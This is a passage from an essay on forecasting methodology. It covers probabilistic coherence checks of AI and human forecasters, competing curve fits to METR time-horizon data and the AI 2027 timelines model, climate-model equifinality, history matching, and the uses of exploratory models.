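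FutureSearch reports that leading agents rarely fail the purely logical checks. Other researchers find frequent failures, but the rate depends on how they ask. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) put related questions to three models in separate chats, and the answers were incoherent more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent in only 3 of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 in only 1. Andrews and Sarkar likewise removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by asking for all 14 probabilities at once. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the person asking had a gut feeling of 70 percent, made the same model much less coherent. Random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence, because 95 percent of its answers were identical across five attempts. Longer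 reasoning isn't a dependable remedy, since *Latent Coherence* (2026) found no association between reasoning length and coherence among seven leading models.

Coherence is more informative when the forecaster answers the questions separately, because a model that sees them all together can adjust its probabilities until they are consistent. A person filling in a table of dates and probabilities can do the same.

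### Does making forecasts coherent improve them?

Paleka and colleagues tried to use their metric to improve a forecaster. For each question, their program also had GPT-4o-mini answer some related questions, found the coherent probabilities that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and used the new probability for the original question. This made the model more coherent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably on other rules, and did not reliably make it more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

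De Finetti's result doesn't guarantee a gain here, because it concerns the total score for a set of forecasts, and the researchers were interested only in the original question. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The second probability cannot be larger than the first, and the smallest correction sets both to 45 percent. If the true probabilities are 40 and 30 percent, the correction improves the second forecast enough to lower the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but it makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate.

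Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of correcting forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. They used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Remaining incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | None |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | None |
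| Average ten answers to the same question | −6.6% | About half |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | 10–18% |

The first two methods both produced perfectly coherent forecasts, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some incoherence. Without access to the reasoning behind each forecast, its improvement shrank from 9.3 percent to 2.7 percent. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining the evidence in different answers, with the incoherence useful mainly as a sign that the answers needed reconciling. FutureSearch's corrections also use more than logic. They slightly improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant.

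Accuracy can also rise while some kinds of coherence worsen. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, rewarding accuracy but not coherence. The model became more accurate on later events. On questions about the years up to 2028, its average arbitrage metric fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent for the "and" rule, but rose by 46 percent for negation. A model that had learned only to avoid contradictions would be unlikely to show this pattern.

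A forecaster can also have a good record on individual questions while its probabilities are incoherent. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods for measuring a model's confidence could appear calibrated while severely violating the rules of probability.

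### Human forecasters

Earlier studies of people had mostly found no link between coherence and accuracy. More experienced doctors gave more accurate estimates but not more coherent ones, and coherence was almost uncorrelated with accuracy among professional economists answering questions about prostate cancer. Zhu and colleagues suspected these studies could not have detected a weak relationship, so they designed a more sensitive study using poker.

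Their participants were 45 novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts, whom they recruited from an online community for professionals. Each participant estimated how often, in 1,000 deals, three cards would match a description such as "all of the same suit". The descriptions came in groups of three that covered every possibility, so the estimates in each group should have added up to 1,000. The participants also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls. The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could compare the estimates with those instead of with a few outcomes that depended on luck.

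To avoid the built-in correlation, Zhu and colleagues measured coherence on one group of questions and accuracy on another. Of the 30 correlations for each type of player, 25 were significantly positive among novices, 16 among occasional players and 27 among experts. None was significantly negative. Differences in recent poker experience explained almost none of the relationship. Zhu and colleagues propose that people estimate a probability by imagining or remembering cases. People who draw on more cases would have less random error in each estimate, which would make their estimates more accurate and more coherent. In their simulations, some sets of questions made the relationship too weak to notice, which would also explain the earlier failures to find it.

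Researchers have used this relationship to combine forecasts from groups. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) addresses groups whose members contradict themselves or skip questions. Researchers adjust each person's probabilities to make them coherent, then give more weight to people who needed less adjustment. Suppose one judge gives an event 70 percent and its negation 30 percent, while another gives 40 and 90. The second judge's nearest coherent forecast is 25 and 75. After this adjustment, a plain average of the two forecasts for the event is 47.5 percent. If the coherent judge gets three times the weight, the average becomes about 59 percent.

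*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes the largest test, which used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 American presidential election. It reports that weighting people by signs of credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than making them coherent without weights. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach by using several related forecasts from each person to improve the group's probability for a single event. *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (Olson and Karvetski, 2013) used only two additional judgements to measure a person's coherence.

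Coherence weighting, unlike weighting people by their past accuracy, can be used for people with no track record. But Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that it sometimes makes the combined forecast less accurate, especially when the weights are very unequal. They distinguish two reasons why it can work. In some tasks, such as combining pieces of information by Bayes' rule, a person has to follow the rules of probability to reach the right answer. In others, coherence is only a clue that the person knows the subject. In the example with two judges, the weighting is a mistake if the second judge knew more about the event but was careless with the arithmetic.

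### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

Ability and care make forecasters more coherent and more accurate on average, so coherence helps to identify good forecasters. But it doesn't show whether a particular forecast is right. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Those forecasts are absurd even though they are perfectly coherent.

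The mistake may be harder to see with AI forecasts, since someone who gives a milestone a 2 percent chance can be as coherent as someone who gives it 98 percent. Coherent probabilities are about as easy to write down for a wrong date as for a right one, so the likelihood ratio for passing this check is close to 1.

FutureSearch argues that it is hard for forecasts to be coherent but wrong, because forecasts that are each defensible on their own would all have to be wrong in a coordinated direction. This argument is fair for 1,430 questions on unrelated subjects. It is weaker for forecasts that come from one worldview, because they can share a single mistake. For example, someone who overestimates how much of research AI can automate will probably expect new models, scientific discoveries and job losses too early.

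The correlation could also weaken if people relied on it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be coherent might learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate, much as their corrected version of GPT-4o-mini did. Andrews proposes using coherence in training, but only in addition to other measures.

### Questions that nobody can score yet

Coherence is most useful where there is no better measure. Forecasts can't be scored against outcomes until their questions resolve, and the Good Judgment Project, the best-known forecasting tournament, resolved only about 500 questions in four years. For short-term questions, researchers can avoid the wait by testing a model on events that happened just after its training data ended. FutureSearch points out that this fails for ten-year forecasts. To score one today, a researcher would have to ask a model to forecast from ten years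 ago, but a current model's training data already includes what happened since then.

Researchers can check the coherence of forecasts about distant events without waiting for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028 for such checks. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on the next day and on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years away. A bettor exploiting the incoherence could guarantee a profit of between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar at each of the three longer ranges, more than three times the figure for the next day.

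We can be less certain what these numbers imply about long-term accuracy. The correlations for AI models come from questions that resolved within days or months, and the poker study used fixed probabilities that the researchers could calculate. If we use coherence to choose whom to trust about 2040, we assume that the habits behind good short-term forecasts also help over decades, when a forecaster's basic assumptions have more time to turn out wrong.

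A definite contradiction is useful even without that assumption. Suppose someone gives an AI milestone a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2040, but 50 percent if governments leave AI development alone and 40 percent if they restrict it. If those are the only two possibilities, the overall probability must lie between 40 and 50 percent. The forecaster can find this mistake today, and looking for its cause may reveal a third possibility they had in mind, such as a war that stops development altogether.

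## Why can models that fit the same past predict different futures?

Models that fit the same past can predict different futures because the record covers only part of the range in which they differ. Their outputs may be almost identical over the years with data and diverge only afterwards. A forecaster then needs some other reason to prefer one model, and that reason can affect the forecast more than the data do.

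In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the timelines model that Lifland and Jurkovic had built for AI 2027. It ended with six curves, each a defensible fit to METR's measurements of AI time horizons. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to never.

### A curve that becomes infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly 40 percent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, and about the same to "superexponential" growth, a term for any curve that rises faster than an exponential. In their version, mentioned earlier, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They described it only in words, and the physicist worked out the equation.

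Let H0 be the starting horizon, T0 the first doubling time, and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The time t needed for n doublings is then a geometric series:

t = T0 + T0(1 − α) + T0(1 − α)² + … + T0(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

Solving for the number of doublings gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) ÷ ln(1 − α)

Each doubling multiplies the horizon by 2, so the horizon at time t is H0 × 2ⁿ, which is the same as

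H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The forecast's central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes (at an 80 percent success rate), a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and α = 0.1. These values make the exponent about −6.58 and the bracket 1 − t/45, with t in months. The horizon reaches about 38 hours after two years and about 9,900 hours (roughly five working years) after three. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. For any later date the formula gives a complex number, which has no meaning as a length of time.

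The curve becomes infinite because the doubling times 4.5, 4.05, 3.645 and so on add up to only 45 months, even if there are infinitely many of them. In general, the curve becomes infinite at T0 ÷ α. That expression does not include the starting horizon, so the date would be the same even if AI systems were far worse today.

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecast's published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, at which an AI system can do essentially nothing. Getting from there to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which would add more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. Yet the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median was 2035, so the change affected many of the simulated futures, but the peak of the distribution barely depended on what AI could do at the start.

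One can defend the curve as an approximation that works for a few years. The simulation stops using it once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, so it never has to reach infinity. Lifland also revised the model to treat the 10 percent as uncertain instead of fixed. But this defence still needs evidence that the approximation is good over the years the forecast uses it.

### Two fits to eleven measurements

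METR's first report had only 11 data points. The physicist fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. The first was the superexponential curve above, without the acceleration that the AI 2027 model added for AI's help with research. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38 percent. The second curve starts from the same 9.5 minutes, and the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t². Growth speeds up on this curve too, but the horizon stays finite at every date.

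The fitted numbers give these horizons, counting years from the start of the simulation in early 2025:

| Years from the start | Superexponential curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −3 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |
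| 5 | Infinite since year 4.6 | 1,650 hours |

Over six years of data, the curves differ by less than the measurements could detect. Five years later, one is infinite and the other is at 1,650 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. A better fitting procedure would not have helped, because the data contained almost no information that could distinguish the curves.

METR itself fitted a plain exponential, and reports that for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 this was a much better fit than a straight line or a hyperbola. The hyperbola's poor fit doesn't rule out the superexponential curve, even though both become infinite at a finite date. Unlike an ordinary hyperbola, whose exponent is fixed at −1, the superexponential curve has an adjustable exponent, so it can stay close to an exponential over the period the data cover and shoot upwards afterwards.

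METR rejected the logistic curve, which rises like an exponential and then levels off, partly because it had seen no sign of progress slowing. It also noted that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a reason not to forecast with a logistic curve, but progress could still level off.

### Six stories and the case for choosing among them

Each of the physicist's six curves comes with an explanation of which data matter and what drives progress. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the horizon a superhuman coder needs, using the central estimates of Jurkovic (1.5 months of human work) and Lifland (10 years).

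| Story | Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest data don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues steadily | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadratic | Growth has been speeding up slowly all along | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
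| METR's long-run trend | The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The physicist endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. The 10-hour ceiling, for instance, was arbitrary. The curves fit equally well only if one accepts the reasons for ignoring some of the data, but such reasons are easy to find. Someone can drop the earliest models because horizons of a few seconds mean little, or discount the latest ones because a recent burst of progress may not last.

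Lifland, replying also for his AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary", but defended the use of arguments from outside the data. The main one is that going from one-hour to one-week projects requires many new skills, whereas going from one-week to one-year projects may require few. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the step from a week to a year might be about half as hard as the step from an hour to a week. Each step is five or six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so this guess leads to roughly the 10 percent rule. Lifland also found the quadratic curve less plausible than the superexponential one, if growth is superexponential at all.

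The physicist doubted that the argument carries over to AI. Language models learn from examples, and far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for year-long ones. Neither side had measurements of tasks that long.

Outside arguments can also be checked, and one of them failed. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would make growth look more superexponential. The physicist pointed out that it would make growth look less superexponential. If older models sat unreleased for longer, they existed earlier than their release dates suggest, so progress since then has been slower than the graph shows. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

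In another case, outside information was a better guide than the fit. The forecast also used RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering. An unrestricted logistic fit to the scores levelled off at about 0.5, close to what AI had already achieved. Lifland replied that this ceiling made no sense because METR's reference solutions score 1.0. He was right to reject the fit, but the forecasters' own ceiling of 2.0 was still a guess.

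Every forecaster who extends a trend chooses a curve for reasons that are not in the data, even one who picks the simplest curve. This is reasonable, but readers should then judge the forecast mainly by those reasons. Lifland estimated that someone who was very confident growth was not inherently superexponential, but accepted the rest of the model, would still give superhuman coders more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The revised model gave 25 to 40 percent. Much of that probability therefore depended on an argument about the difficulty of long tasks, and the fit to METR's data could not provide that argument.

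### What later measurements have excluded

By late 2026, new data was enough to reject the two fastest stories. Both required an 80 percent horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours, by mid-year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that in METR's November update the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The article doesn't give the success rate, but 40 hours is far too short at either 50 or 80 percent. Naam gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, about a tenth of what the two stories required, though this figure is reconstructed from a broader index of AI capability, not measured by METR.

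There were signs of this a year earlier. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. Another commenter pointed out that the superexponential line on AI 2027's website reached 4 hours by the end of that year. Actual progress was slower. The longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, but that was at a 50 percent success rate. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was five and a half times its 80 percent horizon, and the same ratio would put the 80 percent horizon in January at a little under an hour.

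That line was only a rough illustration of the model, so its failure doesn't refute every version of the forecast. Naam's comparison with data from inside AI companies suggests that the line later ran about three times too high on METR's scale, a gap of one and a half doublings, or about half a year at the recent pace. AI 2027 was too cautious on a different measure. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, and found in November that the speed-up was 5 months ahead of the scenario.

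METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 7 months, now looks too slow. Starting from GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that trend would have led to about 10 hours by November 2026. A doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, gives 41 hours. If the reported work week is a 50 percent horizon, it matches the faster rate almost exactly, which favours the "new normal" story. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because new models kept to the faster trend.

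Some of the apparent change in speed comes from the way METR measures it. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so models may have seemed to speed up in that range. This can't be the whole explanation, since growth remained fast well above 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong. Outsiders cannot yet test whether this happened.

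The "last gasp" story is harder to judge. Its ceiling of 10 hours applies to the 80 percent horizon. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as GPT-5's, a 50 percent horizon of one work week corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of about 7 hours, still below the ceiling. Naam's 26.7 hours is well above it. The reported trend shows no sign of slowing, but someone who expects progress to level off can raise the ceiling to 100 hours, and no measurement so far is evidence against that.

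Whether the horizon is growing steadily or superexponentially also remains unclear. The fitted superexponential curve, which becomes infinite in 2029, gives an 80 percent horizon of about 8 hours for November 2026. Steady doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-5's 25 minutes gives 7.5 hours. Both are close to the 7 hours inferred from the work-week report, and no available measurement could distinguish between the two forecasts. By early 2029, however, steady doubling gives about 1,400 hours and the superexponential curve gives 1.6 million.

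In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". They were also unsure what horizon would be enough for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary 80 percent horizon from three years to one because a new model was so impressive. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that change alone brings the milestone about 6 months closer.

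They have therefore added two other ways of estimating the date. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how fast the uplift above 1 is doubling and extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect from an automated coder. With this method they don't have to decide what horizon is enough, but they still have to decide how to extend a trend.

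More data on the same tasks may not settle what the curves imply about models' ability to do research, either. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Two forecasters could agree on every past and future time horizon and still disagree about the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, if only one of them thinks longer horizons will bring skill at such work.

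### Climate models and equifinality

Climate scientists had run into this problem despite having much better data and far more detailed models. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth Century Climate Model Response and Climate Sensitivity*, asked why climate models all reproduced twentieth-century warming reasonably well when their climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, differed by a factor of two to three.

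The models could fit the same past warming because they also differed in forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that causes the warming. Total human-caused forcing varied by a factor of two between models, and those with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Most of the variation came from aerosols, small particles that mainly cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Their effect was uncertain enough that the models' values for it differed threefold.

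A simplified calculation shows how the two differences cancel. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Ignoring the slow response of the oceans,

warming = sensitivity × forcing ÷ 3.7

A model with a sensitivity of 2°C and a past forcing of 2 watts per square metre gives 1.1°C of warming, and so does a model with a sensitivity of 4°C and a forcing of 1 watt. Suppose greenhouse gases add another 3 watts in both. The first model then gives 2.7°C in total and the second 4.3°C. The historical temperature record constrains the product of sensitivity and forcing fairly well, but future warming depends on each separately.

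Kiehl's result means that agreement with past temperatures was weak evidence for any particular climate sensitivity. It doesn't show that modellers deliberately adjusted aerosols to get the right answer, since the pattern could also arise if they kept the versions that looked realistic and dropped the others. It also doesn't cast doubt on warming itself, which all of these models produced. Better measurements of aerosols would help to choose between the models, much as a direct test of AI on very long tasks would help to choose between the time-horizon curves.

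Hydrologists call the general problem equifinality. Keith Beven argues in *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis* (2006) that many model structures and parameter sets can acceptably describe the same observations, so there may be no single best model. A model of a river basin might reproduce the river's past flow with deep soil that drains slowly, or with shallower soil and more evaporation. The two versions could predict different flows in a drought worse than any in the record.

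Beven and Andrew Binley proposed a way of working with this in 1992. The analyst draws thousands of parameter sets at random from plausible ranges, runs the model with each, and compares the results with observations. The analyst then rejects the sets that fit badly, keeps all the others, gives more weight to those that fit better, and uses their combined output as the prediction. In many applications, good fits turn up across almost the whole range of a parameter, which shows that the data hardly constrain it.

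The method's results depend on which fits the analyst accepts and how they weight them. Mantovan and Todini (2006), in *Hydrological Forecasting Uncertainty Assessment*, objected that under the informal scores people often use, additional data do not update the weights as Bayes' rule requires. The range of predictions can then stay wide even when the observations would justify narrowing it. But an analyst who reports only the best-fitting parameter set makes the opposite mistake by hiding how many others fit nearly as well.

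### History matching

History matching is a stricter way of keeping every version of a model that the data allow. Oil engineers first used the term for adjusting a reservoir model until it reproduced the field's past production. In *Pressure Matching for Hydrocarbon Reservoirs* (1997), Craig, Goldstein and colleagues developed a statistical version that aims to discard the settings that cannot plausibly match, instead of finding one that does.

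The analyst begins by choosing the parameters to vary, a range for each, and the observations to compare with. They run the model at a few hundred or thousand settings spread across those ranges. A large model may take days or weeks to run, so they use these results to build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that estimates the output at settings nobody has run and gives a margin of error for each estimate. Then they calculate an implausibility for every setting:

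implausibility = |observation − emulator's estimate| ÷ √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

V₁ is the variance of the observation error, and V₂ is the variance of the emulator error. V₃ is the variance of the model discrepancy, the amount by which even the best setting would miss reality because the model is a simplification. The result is the size of the mismatch, measured in standard deviations of the combined error from these three sources, which could produce a mismatch even at the best setting.

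The usual cut-off is 3 because, for any continuous distribution with a single peak, at least 95 percent of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean (Pukelsheim, *The Three Sigma Rule*, 1994). Analysts therefore don't need to know the exact shape of the errors. With several observations, they usually reject a setting if its largest implausibility is above 3. Sometimes they use the second largest instead, in case the emulator is poor for one observation.

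The remaining settings form the region that is "not ruled out yet". The analyst runs the model again inside that region, builds a more accurate emulator there, and repeats the test, often with observations that were too hard to emulate the first time. Each round is called a wave. The analyst stops when no settings remain, or when the emulator's error is so small compared with the other two that more runs would make little difference.

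The earlier invented example, with a starting horizon of 1 hour, ten doublings to go and a doubling time of 2 to 12 months, can be worked out by hand, so it needs no emulator and V₂ is zero. Suppose the measurement error and the model discrepancy each have a standard deviation of half a doubling, which makes the denominator about 0.71. After one year, the measured horizon is 4 hours, or two doublings. A doubling time of 2 months would have produced six doublings, so its implausibility is 4 ÷ 0.71, or 5.7, and it is ruled out. A doubling time of 12 months would have produced one, which gives an acceptable implausibility of 1.4.

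Doubling times from 2.9 to 12 months all fit the data, so the milestone could come anywhere from 29 to 120 months after the start. If the horizon is 64 hours after three years, still exactly on pace for one doubling every 6 months, only doubling times from 4.4 to 9.3 months still fit, and the milestone falls between 44 and 93 months after the start. A best fit would have given 60 months both times, without showing that the first estimate was much less certain than the second.

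This calculation does not show that 60 months is the most probable date. Implausibility measures only whether a setting has failed, and a low value can mean that the errors are large. To get probabilities, the analyst has to add a prior distribution over the surviving settings and a full description of the errors. History matching can also rule out every setting, in which case the model or one of the stated error margins must be wrong. An ordinary fitting procedure would still return the best setting it found, even if that setting fit badly.

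Williamson, Goldstein and colleagues (2013) applied the method to a climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre in *History Matching for Exploring and Reducing Climate Model Parameter Space*. Using 10,000 runs with different parameters and a small number of historical observations, they ruled out about half of the parameter space. Most of the excluded settings failed on global average surface temperature, and the other observations excluded few of the settings that passed that test.

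The discrepancy variance is the weakest part of the procedure, since it usually rests on the judgement of people who know the model. If they make it large enough, every setting survives. The starting ranges also depend on judgement. When Williamson and colleagues extended the ranges of several parameters, they could not rule out any part of the extensions, so the original limits had been excluding settings that the observations allowed. Similarly, someone who history-matched only steady doubling to METR's record would get a range of doubling times, but no curves that speed up or level off, because they had not included any.

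## What can a model that cannot predict still establish?

A model that cannot predict can still show what follows from a set of assumptions. This is sometimes enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible, or to show that a whole argument depends on one guess. Steven Bankes, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, worked out what such models are good for during a project for the US Army. The Army wanted to measure how much intelligence and electronic warfare contribute to the outcome of a battle, but nobody could test a model of that on a series of real wars.

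### Experiments on a model

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, distinguished predictive models, which people can validate by experiment, from exploratory models, which they cannot. An experiment here means any comparison between a model's output and data from the real system. Simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions allowed such comparisons, and some were very successful despite their size and primitive programming tools. Models for most policy questions cannot be fully tested. Nobody can repeat World War III to check a model of it, and in other cases the historical data are too thin, the starting conditions are guesses, or small errors in the inputs grow into large errors in the output.

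Bankes also counts a match with historical data as an experiment, which may make too many models count as predictive. Oreskes and colleagues argued that agreement with observations only partly confirms a model. Anyone who wants to call a model predictive should therefore check whether it has correctly predicted outcomes that its builder could not have used to build it.

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, which Bankes published a year later, describes predictive modelling as consolidating knowledge into a package. An exploratory model does not consolidate knowledge in this way, so Bankes treats each run as an experiment that gives information about the model itself. In the earlier time-horizon example, ten doublings of 6 months each put the milestone 60 months away. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the milestone is 39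 months away. The two runs establish that the second assumption brings the date forward by 21 months. They give no evidence that doublings are getting shorter, because running the program involves no new observation of AI.

A model run can therefore supply one step in an argument, of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows". The reasons for accepting X, and for caring about Y, have to come from elsewhere. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people keep track of an argument's details but gives them no reason to believe it.

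### Defeating a claim of impossibility

One plausible model can be enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen. Richardson's *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models* discusses the example of Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969). Forrester built a model of a generic city to find out why many American cities had grown, stagnated and then declined. He deliberately left out the suburbs, and the model city decayed anyway. This is a good argument against the claim that cities cannot decay unless suburbs draw people and businesses away.

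The result doesn't show that suburbs were harmless in Cleveland or Philadelphia. It depends on the model being plausible, and Forrester had no measurements for many of its numbers. Richardson's answer is that made-up numbers have to produce realistic ratios, such as roughly as many jobs as workers and roughly as many homes as households. This consistency check is fairly easy to pass, so the case for the model also depends on whether people and businesses behave as Forrester assumed.

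According to Richardson, if no careful experiment with the model had produced decay, Forrester would have had to conclude that suburbs were crucial. This goes too far, because another model without suburbs might have produced decay. Failing to find an example in one model doesn't prove that something is impossible, though a single example is enough to refute such a claim.

Finding more ways an outcome could happen doesn't necessarily make it more likely. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios* cites an energy study that found 441 technically feasible and cost-effective ways for Europe to become carbon neutral. If the study's assumptions about technology and costs are sound, one of these ways would be enough to show that the goal is technically possible. The other 440 give governments more choice, but whether Europe takes any of them depends largely on politics.

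### Arguing from a model that is too kind

A false model can still support a conclusion if analysts know the direction of its error. This is called an a fortiori ("with stronger reason") argument. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) lists it among the legitimate uses of models that conflict with data, are grossly implausible in some respect, or are only conjecture.

Hodges, also at RAND, gives an example from the US Air Force, whose spare-parts models assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of research had shown. An analyst can use such a model to compare a supply system that responds quickly to shortages with one that relies on predicting them. If the responsive system does better even in the model, where failures are easier to predict, its advantage should be larger in reality.

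The argument needs three things to be true: the responsive system wins in the model, real failures are less predictable than the model's, and unpredictability favours the responsive system. Running the model establishes only the first, and the failure records show the second. For the third, Hodges relies on the common-sense view that a supply system that cannot adapt will suffer more from disruption. An analyst could test this by making failures less predictable in the same model, but Hodges accepts such a test only if the model's sole fault is wrong numbers.

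A model whose assumptions favour the thing being tested can provide evidence against it, even when it can't provide evidence for it. A colleague of Hodges assessed new weapons with a combat simulation called JANUS, in which the weapons worked as advertised and never had bad luck. A weapon that does badly under these conditions would presumably do worse in a real battle, so the Army has a reason to reject it. Doing well in the simulation isn't enough to justify buying a weapon, because the test is too easy.

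### Conclusions that hold in every plausible model

Bankes describes the goal of exploration as finding conclusions that hold across all plausible models, so that people can rely on them without knowing which model is right. In the time-horizon example, suppose the present horizon is 1 hour, the doubling time is between 2 and 12 months, and the milestone requires a horizon between 250 and 20,000 hours, roughly the gap between Jurkovic's estimate and Lifland's. The fastest doubling time and the lowest threshold give the earliest date, which is eight doublings of 2 months each, or 16 months, away. Every other combination takes longer, so none reaches the milestone within a year.

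This conclusion is stronger than saying that some date is "not ruled out", because it excludes something. But all the models in the example assume steady doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 months and each one after it takes 20 percent less time than the one before, as in the fastest of the six curves in the physicist's critique, eight doublings take just over 8 months. Someone who says that the milestone is at least a year away then has to argue, on grounds other than the runs, that such rapid acceleration is implausible.

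Bankes accepts that analysts can almost never examine every plausible model, because there are usually infinitely many. They must choose a sample, partly by judgement, and a conclusion that holds throughout the sample may fail in a model nobody tried. Agreement among the models is therefore stronger evidence when they differ in the assumptions people dispute. Analysts apply a similar idea in robust decision making, where they look for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures.

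### Surprises

Even simple models can surprise the people who build them. Forrester told Richardson that he spent two weeks using the *Urban Dynamics* model to test low-cost housing, a popular policy for reviving cities in the 1960s. The policy tended to improve conditions at first, but later it stopped working or made them worse. He then tried demolishing the worst slum housing, which made conditions worse before it made them better. Forrester had probably not expected either result, though both followed from assumptions he had written. A city government would still need evidence that its residents and employers behave like those in the model.

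Some surprising results are a reason to doubt a model's assumptions. Hodges describes simple combat models in which one side withdraws once the other outnumbers it by a certain ratio. The rule sounds reasonable, but other RAND researchers found that tiny changes in some inputs could completely change the outcome of the battle. Modellers could then look for evidence that real combat is this sensitive, or give up one of their assumptions.

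Hodges attributes most surprising model results to errors in the data or the program, or to the precision a computer requires. For example, officers may believe that troops move more slowly over difficult ground, but a program needs an exact speed for each kind of ground, and those speeds can produce results that no one's vague belief implied.

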